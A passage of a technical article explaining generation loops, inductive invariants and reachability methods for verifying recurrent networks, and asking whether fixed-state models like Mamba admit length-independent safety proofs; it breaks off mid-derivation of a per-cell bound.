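# Whether language models with a fixed-size state can be verified by inductive invariants

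## Text generation as a loop, and what each kind of model remembers

A language model is a program that continues a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes how likely each token is to come next given the text so far. Most language models in use are transformers, neural networks that store some numbers for every token they process, so their memory grows with the text. A smaller family, of which Mamba is the best-known member, compresses the text so far into a fixed-size block of numbers, as did the recurrent neural networks that dominated language processing before the transformer.

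Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, rather than testing it many times and finding no fault. Such proofs exist for recurrent networks. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) used inductive invariants, an old tool for studying software loops, to reduce a question about a network that runs for many steps to questions about a single step. If constant-size memory made this possible, the same method should work for Mamba and related models, but perhaps not for transformers. Judging this reasoning requires knowing what kind of loop a language model runs and what it carries from one step to the next.

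### The generation loop

In autoregressive generation the program produces one token at a time and feeds each one back in as the next input. Without the details it looks like this:

```
repeat:
    state  = update(state, token)
    scores = readout(state)
    token  = choose(scores)
```

The state is everything the model carries from one token to the next. It does not include the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because they stay the same throughout. While the program is working through the user's prompt, it ignores the scores and feeds the model the next token from the prompt. After that, it feeds the model the token it has just chosen. To choose a token, the program uses the softmax function to turn the scores, which cover the whole vocabulary, into probabilities. It then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the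 probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same prompt can lead to different texts.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop formally. Each step computes a probability distribution from the current context, draws a token and appends it, dropping the oldest token to keep the context at a fixed length. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The paper also fixes the output length in advance, at some number L. Real systems also stop, either when the model produces a special end-of-text token or when the output reaches a limit set by the operator, but the body of the loop does not specify when. A proof about every possible reply cannot assume that L is small.

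Exhaustive checking is infeasible even for small L, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L possible outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its openly released transformers, gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^102 possible texts of 20 tokens.

### Reachable states, safety properties and invariants

Verification researchers describe this loop as a transition system. In the definition Jacoby and colleagues use, it consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a relation that pairs each state with the states that can follow it. For a language model, the state is the stored numbers, and one step is one pass through the loop. Which states can follow depends on which tokens may come next. An open-loop analysis allows any token, while a closed-loop analysis allows only tokens the model would generate. The reachable set contains every state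 the system can reach from its starting state under the allowed inputs.

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, so a finite run can refute it. For example, "the text never contains this password" fails as soon as the password is complete, whatever text follows. Nazeri and colleagues build this into their definition by counting every continuation of a harmful partial reply as harmful too. Their simplest example is a blacklist of forbidden tokens. "Every reply eventually ends" is not a safety property, because a reply of any length might still end at the next token.

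The difference between checking many steps and proving a claim for all of them is easiest to see on a loop of two lines:

```
x = 0
repeat:  x = 0.5·x + u        (u may be any number from −1 to 1)
```

Suppose the claim is that x always stays between −2 and 2. A tester could run the loop a million times with random values of u and never see a violation, but this would be evidence, not proof. Unrolling the loop can prove the claim for a fixed number of steps. The body of the loop is copied once per step, so ten steps become one long calculation with no loop, and the tester can work out every value that x might take. After one step x lies between −1 and 1, after two between −1.5 and 1.5, after three between −1.75 and 1.75, and after ten between about −1.998 and 1.998. Extending the proof to an eleventh step requires another copy of the body.

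The invariant argument is shorter. If x lies between −2 and 2, then half of x lies between −1 and 1, and adding u keeps the result between −2 and 2. So no step takes x out of the interval. Since x starts at 0, which is inside the interval, it stays inside after any number of steps.

The interval from −2 to 2 is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leaves. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), which concerns proofs about computer hardware, uses the customary names for these two conditions, initiation and consecution. To prove a safety property, one must also check that the set contains no bad state. The set can be an over-approximation, meaning a larger, simpler set than the set of reachable states. In the toy loop, x gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it, so the interval is slightly larger than the reachable set. Proofs about an over-approximation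 are sound, because whatever holds for all its members holds for the reachable states, but they can fail even when the property is true. For example, the interval from −10 to 10 is also an inductive invariant of this loop, but it is too large to prove that x stays below 3.

If the factor is 1 instead of 0.5, the loop adds up its inputs, and the claim that x stays between −100 and 100 can fail at step 101. Even an exhaustive check of the first 100 steps would miss this. An attempt at induction exposes the problem immediately, because a single step can take x from 100 to 101.

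A claim can be true even if the induction fails. With the factor 0.5, for example, x never equals 5, but the set of all numbers other than 5 is not an inductive invariant, because x = 8 and u = 1 give a next value of 5. The loop never reaches 8, but the claim alone does not rule it out. The solution is to prove something stronger, here that x stays between −2 and 2, which implies the original claim. As *Large Lemma Miners* notes, complex properties often need this, and the real work is finding the stronger statement. Jacoby and colleagues point out that finding one automatically is typically undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can succeed in every case. Checking a proposed invariant only requires reasoning about one step of the loop. Methods differ in how they find the invariant, and they fail when they cannot find one.

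Unrolling avoids that search but makes the network larger. According to Jacoby and colleagues, unrolling a recurrent network for t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes, where n is the number of memory units (the places where the network keeps a value for the next step). In the worst case, the time needed to verify the unrolled network grows exponentially with its size, so they considered the method usable only for small networks and short inputs.

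Checks with a fixed horizon are still used, and for language models they can be quite sophisticated. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, examined a small transformer that plans manufacturing operations. From its token probabilities they built a Markov chain, a system of states with a probability attached to each step, and gave it to a standard checking program. The states of the chain are the token sequences so far. Each step lengthens the sequence, so the chain can never return to an earlier state, and the construction has to stop at some limit, by default 20 tokens. The method adds the probability of all paths that run past the limit, or down branches too unlikely to pursue, to the width of the final interval. This seems acceptable for short manufacturing plans, but for a chatbot that writes thousands of tokens,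 most of the probability would presumably end up in the unexamined part.

A further limitation matters more here. Spieker and colleagues designed their guarantee for desirable outcomes, such as a completed and correct plan. They acknowledge that, for a violation, a result of zero does not certify that the violation cannot occur. An inductive invariant would prove that it cannot occur at any length.

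### What attention carries

Spieker and colleagues treat the state as the text so far. This is always legitimate, since that text determines everything that follows. But no model works on the raw text alone, and what a model stores depends on its architecture.

A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. For the token at position t a head computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, and its output is a weighted average of their values:

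o_t = w_{t,1} v_1 + w_{t,2} v_2 + … + w_{t,t} v_t

w_{t,i} = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / [exp(q_t · k_1 / √d) + … + exp(q_t · k_t / √d)]

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and q_t · k_i is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head can give nearly all its weight to one token from 3,000 positions earlier if that token's key matches the current query.

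Both sums run up to t, which matters for verification. The head needs one key and one value at the first token, two of each at the second, and a thousand of each at the thousandth. A token's representation does not depend on later tokens, so the program can compute its key and value once and store them in the key–value cache. The program discards each query after one step. Every pass through the loop therefore adds one key and one value to the cache, in every layer and for every head that has its own, and the standard design never removes any. In *Mamba*, the paper that introduced that architecture, Gu and Dao (2023) write that attention does not compress its context at all, and that this explains why it is both so effective and so inefficient.

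### What a state-space layer carries

A state-space layer replaces the growing sum by an update of a fixed number of entries:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The vector u_t is the layer's input at position t, h_t is the layer's state, and y_t is the output, or readout, that goes on to the rest of the network. The matrix A_t, which multiplies the old state, is the transition. After the update, the program can overwrite h_{t−1}. Everything the layer retains of the text is in h_t.

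In the earlier models of this type, the coefficients are constants. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) introduced the best known of these models, S4, in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. They started from the equation x′(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), which engineers have long used to describe systems in continuous time, and converted it into a step-by-step rule by choosing a step size Δ. This gives the recurrence above, with the same A, B and C at every position. The toy loop of the previous pages is the smallest possible example, with one state number, A = 0.5 and B = 1.

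If one substitutes the equation into itself, starting from a zero state, the state becomes

h_t = B u_t + A B u_{t−1} + A² B u_{t−2} + …

so that the contribution of an input k steps back is A^k B times that input. This has a practical advantage. Since the factors are known beforehand, training can process all positions of a text at once as a convolution (a sliding weighted sum), and only generation has to go step by step. Gu and colleagues reported generation 60 times faster than with standard autoregressive models. The drawback is visible in the same formula. How strongly an input persists depends on how long ago it came and not at all on what it was. A name on which the whole story turns fades at the same rate as a comma.

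Gu and Dao showed the weakness with a task called selective copying, in which a model has to memorise 16 tokens scattered at random among thousands of filler tokens. A network with S4 layers reached 18.3 per cent accuracy, and the same network with selective layers, whose coefficients depend on the input, reached 97.0 per cent.

The mechanism in Mamba works as follows. At every position the layer computes a step size Δ_t, and also B_t and C_t, from its current input. The matrix A itself remains a constant of the trained model, with negative entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but it enters the recurrence only through the formula A_t = exp(Δ_t A), and so the transition changes from token to token after all. When Δ_t is close to zero, A_t is close to 1, and the layer keeps its state and all but ignores the input. A large Δ_t pushes A_t towards 0, which wipes the old state and replaces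 it with new content. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one state number, A = −1 and B = 1, the update reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t u_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the input. The new state is then a mixture of the old state and the input, and the input itself sets the proportions.

Because A is diagonal, no state number in a layer feeds directly into another. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, use this to split the computation into what they call cells, each updating one number by its own recurrence. A layer with D channels (parallel streams of input) and N state numbers per channel has D × N cells. They also observe that the released Mamba code computes the input term by a different formula from the exact one they analyse, so any proof about the software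 must account for this difference.

Mamba's recurrence is linear in h only once the coefficients are given, so the model as a whole is neither a linear system nor five million independent ones. In the bottom layer, the coefficients depend on recent tokens. In every layer above, they depend on the output of the layer below, and through that layer's state on the entire text. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) describes both generations of the architecture with one general form, h_t = gate(x_t) · h_{t−1} + inc(x_t), where x_t is the layer's input and the output is a nonlinear function of h_t and x_t. The model is of the S4 type if the gate is the same matrix for every input, and the form covers Mamba if the gate is a diagonal matrix that may vary with the input.

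The state also includes a small buffer of recent inputs. Before the recurrence, each channel of a Mamba block passes through a short convolution, a weighted sum of the current input and the few before it, so the program must store those few inputs during generation. The buffer also has a constant size, and it is much easier to reason about than h_t because each entry stays in it for only a few tokens.

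### How large the two memories are

Published configurations allow a rough comparison. Mamba-2.8B, the largest model of the original series, is a convenient case. The configuration file that xiuyul published with *mamba-2.8b-zephyr*, a fine-tuned copy of it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 64 layers and a width of 2,560. Gu and Dao double the width inside each block, which gives 5,120 channels. The number of state entries per channel is 16, according to *Stuffed Mamba* (2024), a study of how such models forget. The recurrent state thus contains

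64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 numbers.

For the transformer side, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an 8-billion-parameter version with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads, so that each head works with vectors of 4,096 / 32 = 128 entries. To save memory, groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, which leaves 8 sets per layer. Each token therefore adds

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers

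to the cache, the factor 2 standing for one key and one value. Dividing the one figure by the other gives exactly 80. Up to 80 tokens, which is a short paragraph, the transformer carries less than Mamba does, and beyond that it carries more.

| Tokens processed | Mamba-2.8B, recurrent state | Llama 3 8B, cache |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,242,880 | 655,360 |
| 80 | 5,242,880 | 5,242,880 |
| 8,192 | 5,242,880 | 536,870,912 |
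| 131,072 | 5,242,880 | 8,589,934,592 |

The last row shows the longest context Meta built the Llama 3 models to handle, and at that length the cache is about 1,640 times the size of Mamba's state. The comparison uses two older models of unequal size and counts numbers, not bytes. It also leaves out the convolution buffer. If the convolution spans four positions, the program has to keep three earlier inputs per channel, which adds 983,040 numbers and moves the crossing point from 80 tokens to 95. The choice of model has a larger effect on the crossing point. *Stuffed Mamba* reports that the successor, Mamba-2, has a state eight times as large at a similar model size, which would put the crossing at 640 tokens.

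Measurements on newer models show the same pattern. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) compares several architectures after identical training. The Mamba-2 model used 20 megabytes on every test. A transformer of the Llama 3 type needed 2.6 megabytes on short common-sense questions but 143.7 on a retrieval test with 4,000 tokens of input. Memory use grew more slowly in a hybrid model, which mixes fixed-state layers with attention layers, from 17.8 to 35.5 megabytes. The paper's proposed transformer discards cache entries it no longer needs and stayed below 25 megabytes at up to 16,000 tokens, although the exact size varies with the input.

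A fixed-size state can therefore still be large. Unrolling a recurrence with 5,242,880 state numbers for only 100 tokens would add about 519 million nodes, by the count that Jacoby and colleagues give for recurrent networks. If anything can be proved about such a model at every length, the proof will have to use an invariant or something like it.

### A fixed list of variables

The methods for recurrent networks assume that a network has the same memory units at every step and that only their values change. Jacoby and colleagues write an invariant as a formula that bounds the value each unit can hold. Because the formula refers to the same variables at step 1 and step 1,000, the verifier can assume it holds before a step and check whether it still holds afterwards.

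Mamba's state is a fixed but very long list of variables, made up of the entries of h_t in each layer and the contents of the convolution buffers. A transformer's cache gains new entries with each token, and a formula over the old entries places no condition on the new ones, though it is not obvious that this prevents a proof. The form of the older argument fits fixed-state models, at least. It is still an open question whether the methods that found invariants for small recurrent networks can find useful ones for a model with millions of numbers in its state and transitions that change with every token.

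## How invariants and reachable sets were computed for recurrent networks

The first verification tools for neural networks handled feed-forward networks, which have no loop, so numbers pass through each layer only once. Most neurons in these studies compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, so a neuron either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. Such a network can be written exactly as a list of linear inequalities with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron. A solver for mixed-integer linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) can then determine, for example, whether any input in a given range can push an output above 16. In the worst case the solver has to try every combination of yes and no, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron.

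A recurrent network does not fit this scheme, because a neuron's output at one step comes back as an input at the next. Researchers had to remove this loop to use the existing solvers.

### One copy per step

The direct way is to unroll it, as Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) did in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. Their networks compute the new memory from the old memory and the current input:

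h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

In the unrolled network, the hidden states h_1, h_2, h_3 and so on become successive layers. This feed-forward network provably gives the same output as the original on every input sequence of the chosen length. Later inputs have to pass through the earlier layers until they are used. The network can either multiply all inputs by U at the start and carry the products forward, or carry the raw inputs and multiply each one by U only when it is used.

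Akintunde and colleagues tried both on a controller with 16 memory units, meant to keep a pendulum upright. At every step the controller reads the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and pushes with a force of 1 in one direction or the other. The pendulum starts upright or leaning very slightly to the right, and they checked whether it can be more than a small angle ε to the left of vertical after n steps. For n = 3 and ε = π/70 (about 0.045 radians), the tool found a run where this happens. The pendulum starts upright and motionless, the controller pushes the same way every time, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left.

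The computation needed for such exact answers grows faster than the number of steps. The pendulum's next position depends on what the controller did, so at every step the procedure adds a new unrolled copy of the controller that covers the whole history up to that point. One step needed 273 variables. Eight steps needed 11,130 if the network carried the products forward, and 4,970 if it carried the raw inputs, which here are two numbers per step instead of sixteen. The eight-step questions took between 4 and 12 minutes with the larger encoding. They took less than a second with the smaller one, although one seven-step question took 32 seconds.

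A controller with 16 units, followed for eight steps, is still a small problem.

### Replacing the past with a bound

Jacoby and colleagues removed the loop without copying anything. They cut the connection that brings a memory unit's old value back and put an ordinary input in its place. The network is then feed-forward and describes a single step. Taken alone, this is far too permissive, because the new input could have any value at all, including values the memory never reaches. So they restrict it with a bound that depends on the time. A second new input, t, stands for the number of the step, and the memory m has to satisfy

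α_l (t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u (t − 1)

This is a template, a fixed form of invariant with constants (here α_l and α_u) that the program has to find. The factor is t − 1 because the memory at step t holds the value from the previous step, and it is zero at the first step. The one-step network has just one more neuron than the original, for the input t, regardless of how many steps are being verified.

The solver for feed-forward networks then checks whether the new memory can violate the bound for step t + 1, assuming the bound holds at step t. It also checks whether the output can violate the property at any step up to a stated maximum, again assuming the bound holds. If neither violation is possible, the property holds for the original network up to that maximum.

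The paper's main example is a network with one neuron. At each step t, it computes v = max(0, m + x), outputs v, and stores v as the next m. The inputs x lie between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1).

- At t = 1 the memory is 0, and the bound is 0.
- If m ≤ 3(t − 1), then v ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is exactly the bound for step t + 1.
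- For t up to 5, v is at most 15, so the output stays below 16.

The claim becomes false at step 6, because six inputs of 3 add up to 18, so no invariant could prove it without the five-step limit. For the toy loop in the previous section, the invariant was the interval from −2 to 2 at every step. Here the set of allowed states widens as t grows, so it is an inductive invariant only if t is part of the state.

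The program finds the constant α_u by binary search. It raises α_u if the inductive step fails, because the bound is too tight, and lowers it if the step succeeds but the property does not follow, because the bound is too loose. In the example, any value from 3 to just under 3.25 works. Below 3, a single input of 3 can break the bound, and at 3.25 the bound allows an output of 4 × 3.25 + 3 = 16 at the fifth step. If the search fails, the property may be false, or it may be true but impossible to prove with a bound of this form.

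### When memory units interact

Real networks have more than one memory unit. If the units sit in different layers, the method works upwards, using the bounds it has proved for one layer to bound the next. The template is linear in t, but a unit in a higher layer can grow faster than that. In an example from the appendix, a second unit adds up the outputs of the first. These can grow like 3t, so the total can grow like 3 + 6 + … + 3t, which is quadratic in t. For five steps, Jacoby and colleagues propose the bound 9(t − 1), which is true but not inductive by their own one-step test. At t = 4 it allows a memory of 27, and the first layer can add 12, giving 39, which exceeds the 36 permitted at the next step. The constant must be at least 15 to pass the test for five steps and at least 60 for 20 steps, so it depends on the number of steps even though the network stays the same size.

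Units in the same layer are harder to bound, because each one feeds all the others. In a second example, the first of two units computes max(0, m_1 + m_2 − x), again with x between −3 and 3. Suppose the candidate bounds are m_1 ≤ 8(t − 1) and m_2 ≤ 0. The first passes the inductive test, since 8(t − 1) + 3 is less than 8t. The second fails, because m_2 can become positive, so the program loosens it to m_2 ≤ 2(t − 1). This change breaks the first bound, because the first unit can now reach 10(t − 1) + 3, which is more than 8t from the fourth step on. (The paper sets the example at three steps, where 8 is still just enough.) With eight units there are sixteen constants, and a change to any of them can invalidate others.

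The halving search cannot handle this, so Jacoby and colleagues used an integer-programming solver to choose all the constants of a layer together. The constraints require the inductive step to succeed for every unit at every step up to the maximum, and the solver minimises the total width of the bounds. It either returns constants that satisfy every constraint or reports that none exist. If the resulting invariant is too weak to prove the property, their program, RnnVerify, adds constraints that force each bound to be slightly tighter and solves again. Writing out one set of constraints per step reintroduces some of the computation that unrolling requires, but only for one layer at a time. In their experiments this was never the bottleneck, and RnnVerify spent 85 per cent of its time checking inductive steps.

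### The speaker-recognition experiments

The six test networks identify who is speaking in a recording. Each had about 220 neurons: 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units per layer, five ordinary layers of 32 neurons, and 20 outputs, one for each speaker. The property checked was adversarial robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the answer. Jacoby and colleagues picked 25 random inputs, held each constant over time, and let each of its 40 numbers vary by up to 0.01 at every step. For every length from 2 to 20 steps, they checked whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first at the final step. This gave 2,850 queries, one for each combination of network, input and length.

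RnnVerify reported proofs for 1,919 of 2,850 queries on six networks, or 67 per cent, and was inconclusive on the other 931. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the mean 48.67 seconds, and one query took more than an hour and a half. On a seventh, smaller network, RnnVerify answered a query of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

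The 1,919 proofs were spread unevenly across the six networks. The two networks with two memory units per recurrent layer passed at every length and account for 950 of the proofs. The network with eight units in a single layer passed for all 25 inputs at two steps, for 5 at three steps, and for 2 from the fourth step on. Another network, with eight units split into two layers of four, kept all 25 proofs up to six steps before falling to 9. Interaction between units within a layer seems to hinder the proofs most, although with six networks this is only an impression.

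Success also declined with length because of the template. Jacoby and colleagues note that the neurons' values usually did not grow much over time, whereas the bounds did. For example, in the toy loop x = 0.5·x + u, with u between −1 and 1, the tightest upper bound of the form α(t − 1) that passes the inductive test has α = 1. After 100 updates, this bound allows values up to 100, although x never reaches 2. A constant bound would have covered every length, but the linear template cannot express one, so RnnVerify proves a property only up to a stated maximum length.

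### Carrying the whole set forward

The alternative to guessing a bound is to compute the reachable set step by step. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, represent sets of memory values as stars. A star consists of all points

c + s_1 v_1 + … + s_m v_m

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the numbers s_1 to s_m must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Every bounded shape with flat faces and no dents can be written in this way. Multiplying a star by a matrix only changes the centre and the directions. Adding a second star, in this case the one that describes the possible inputs at the current step, puts the two lists of directions and inequalities together. One step of the recurrence therefore needs no copy of the network until it comes to the ReLU.

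The method checks the range of each neuron's sum. If the range lies entirely above zero, the neuron's value stays the same, and if it lies entirely below, the value becomes zero. If the range includes both signs, the exact method splits the star in two and continues with both halves. With n memory units and p outputs, this can produce up to 2^(Tn + p) stars after T steps. The number varied widely in practice. On the small seventh network, with 20 steps, several inputs needed only one star throughout, but one input produced 4,181 stars and took more than six minutes.

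To avoid the splitting, Tran and colleagues also offer an over-approximation. A neuron's input x and output y lie on a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. If x can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the method replaces the bent line by the triangle around it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u (x − l) / (u − l)

This keeps a single star and adds one variable and three inequalities per uncertain neuron. A setting controls how much computation the program uses to find l and u, so a user can accept looser sets for a faster run.

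Without that loosening, the method proved 2,463 of the 2,850 queries on the same six networks. Tran and colleagues list 2,191 proofs for the older tool, RnnVerify, compared with 1,919 in its original paper, which makes the two methods harder to compare. The counts for each length, out of 25 inputs, show where the methods differ.

| Memory units per recurrent layer | RnnVerify, 5 steps | Stars, 5 steps | RnnVerify, 20 steps | Stars, 20 steps |
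|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 | 12 | 25 |
| 4 and 2 | 19 | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 17 |

The improvement is large for the single layer of eight units, because stars keep track of how the units vary together and separate bounds do not. RnnVerify does better in the first two rows, but there is reason to doubt those results. On the small seventh network, it declared all 25 inputs robust at every length, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. When Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported all 25 as robust.

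The results may disagree partly because Jacoby and colleagues asked only about the second-ranked speaker, whereas the star method looks for any change of answer. That difference hardly explains proofs that survive a hundredfold increase in the disturbance, and a fault in the program or its encoding seems more likely. The reasoning behind the method is unaffected, but the 1,919 proofs are best read as what the tool reported, and the ratio between the two methods as approximate.

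With stars, the user doesn't have to unroll the network, but the description of the reachable set still grows with the length of the sequence. Each step adds the variables that describe its input, so with 40 inputs per step, a star at step 20 has at least 800 variables. On the network with two layers of four units, the average time rose from 0.07 seconds at five steps to 509 seconds at 20.

### Proofs without a time limit

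None of the methods so far proves a property for inputs of every length. Such a proof requires a set of reachable states that stops growing as the input gets longer. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues looked for such sets in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, using networks that perform the decision-making tasks neuroscientists give to people and animals. According to Jacoby and colleagues, Zhang's group used a fixed-point analysis to compute invariants in the form of polytopes, which are bodies with flat faces.

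Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) presented the first sound algorithm of this kind for controllers in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extended it to multiple agents and a richer language of properties, including claims that something will eventually happen. Their framework defines the state as the environment's state together with the agents' memory. They proved that an algorithm can decide any question with a fixed horizon, but that none can decide every question without one.

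The program searches for an invariant in two ways. The first starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds the states that can follow. If a step adds no new states, the set is the smallest invariant containing the initial states. The second starts with the whole state space and computes which states can be reached from anywhere in it after one step, then two steps, and so on. If every state reachable after k steps is safe, the system is safe from step k onwards wherever it began, and the program only has to check the steps before k from the actual initial states.

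Suppose the claim about the toy loop is that x stays between −2.5 and 2.5. The first search works outwards from x = 0. Its intervals keep growing towards 2 without reaching it, so the search never ends, although the claim is true. The second search works inwards from a state space of −10 to 10, and its limits shrink to 6, 4, 3 and then 2.5. After four steps every possible state is inside the permitted range, which proves the claim.

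How the program computes a step matters as much as the direction. The cheap way is to store a box, one interval for each coordinate. Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which this goes badly wrong. Two inputs x_1 and x_2 lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

y_1 = max(0, x_2 − x_1), y_2 = max(0, x_1 + x_2), z_t = max(0, y_1 − y_2 + z_{t−1})

with z starting at 0. The box for y_1 runs from 0 to 1 and the box for y_2 from 0 to 2. Going by the boxes, y_1 could be 1 while y_2 is 0, so z could reach 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. In fact y_1 can never exceed y_2, because both depend on the same inputs, and z stays at 0 forever. The exact integer program preserves this connection. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use boxes first, to settle easy cases and to identify neurons whose sign is certain, and leave the rest to the solver.

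Their best result concerns a cart with a pole balanced on top. The controller receives the cart's position and the pole's angle and pushes the cart left or right. The property is that the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle always stays within a given limit. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved that the pole stays balanced indefinitely, and no query took longer than 11.7 seconds. A network with a single layer of 16 units violated the property within a few steps. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four queries exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds.

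This proof holds for every length and covers a closed loop, in which the controller's actions determine its next input. It applies only to a cart that starts at the centre with the pole upright. The method cannot handle the trigonometric functions in the equations of motion, so the proof concerns a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart.

The same group went back to fixed horizons for harder systems. They asked whether a simulated lunar lander, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 units, would have a tilt below a limit after a certain number of steps. They ran three methods on the same questions. The table gives the range of times in seconds over three tilt limits.

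| Steps | Unrolling, Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Verification has become much faster since 2019. Unrolling took more than two hours for five steps, while the newest method handles ten in under ten minutes. But the times in the last column still increase by a factor of about eight or more between step 5 and step 10. Boxes alone settled almost no cases beyond the second step.

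### Forwards and backwards

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) represents an exact reachable set as a single hybrid zonotope instead of the long list of stars. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points obtained by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has directions whose multiplier must be either −1 or 1, and linear equations that relate the multipliers to each other. With nine of these two-valued multipliers, it can describe up to 512 separate pieces.

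Each neuron with an uncertain sign adds one two-valued multiplier, four ordinary ones and three equations, so the size of the description grows linearly with the number of such neurons. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region can still take exponential time, because it requires solving an integer program over the two-valued multipliers. A user can cap the number of two-valued multipliers. The method then treats the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and uses the triangle approximation for the others.

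Zhang and Xu's method is new in that it also runs backwards. They compute the set of all pairs of a first state and the state it leads to at step t. Restricting the first state to the real starting states gives the states the system can reach, and restricting the second to an unsafe region gives the starting states that lead there. When a proof fails, this identifies every starting state that leads to the unsafe region, whereas a solver would normally return one example.

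Their demonstration uses two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 memory units imitates the carts, another with 8 units imitates their controller, and the output of each feeds the other. The analysis covers states up to step 5, with a tenth of a second between steps. Nine neurons had uncertain signs by step 5. They obtained the exact sets by representing all nine exactly, and they also recovered the initial states that reach a small unsafe region at step 5. The guarantee again covers only steps up to the chosen horizon, and it applies to the network that imitates the carts, which may differ from the carts.

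### Had anyone verified a language generator?

The networks in these studies were either classifiers or controllers. Jacoby and colleagues and Tran and colleagues checked networks that recognize speakers, and *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, 2024) applied star sets to audio classifiers built from LSTMs, a more elaborate type of recurrent network. The networks in the other studies controlled pendulums, poles, carts and landers. None of these projects verified a network that writes text, although recurrent networks were a standard tool for language at the time and Jacoby and colleagues mention translation as a reason to care about them.

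Mamba and its relatives reopen an old route to verified language models only in a mathematical sense. Their state has a fixed list of variables, which allows the same one-step argument that transformers had made look inapplicable. But there was no established practice of proving properties of recurrent text generators before transformers, though a small example may exist elsewhere. The work on controllers comes closest, since their outputs also influence their later inputs. However, the properties proved for controllers concern positions and angles, which are much easier to express as inequalities than anything one would want to prove about a text.

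Hosseini and colleagues remark that their framework could accommodate state-space models such as Mamba, though they ran it only on recurrent networks with ReLU. The framework requires every operation to be piecewise linear or close to it, and a selective layer multiplies its state by an exponential that depends on the input. Size is a bigger obstacle. The lunar-lander controller, the largest recurrent memory in these experiments, has 64 units, and the state of Mamba-2.8B has about 82,000 times as many numbers. An integer program that treats them all jointly would be too large to solve. Mamba's diagonal transitions may help, because the interactions that made RnnVerify fail at eight units do not arise in the same form within a layer.

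## A bound on Mamba's state that holds at every length

Mamba's transitions are diagonal, so a proof can treat each cell (one state number with its own recurrence) separately. A larger model only requires repeating the same short argument for more cells. Humphries and Midgley used this to prove a bound on every cell that holds for text of any length, without using a solver or searching for constants.

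### One cell as a weighted average

Mamba's recurrence comes from an equation in continuous time, so its designers had to decide what the input does between one token and the next. The exact rule, called a zero-order hold, treats the input as constant for a period of length Δ_t and solves the equation for that period. If −λ is the cell's entry in the matrix A, with λ positive, the result is

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) c_t

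a_t = exp(−λΔ_t), c_t = B_t u_t / λ

Here a_t is the transition, and c_t, which Humphries and Midgley call the equilibrium, is the value at which the state would settle if the input stopped changing. Since λ and Δ_t are positive, a_t lies between 0 and 1 for every input, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the equilibrium.

An average of two numbers cannot lie outside the range between them. Suppose that |c_t| ≤ M at every step and that the old state satisfies |h_{t−1}| ≤ M. Then

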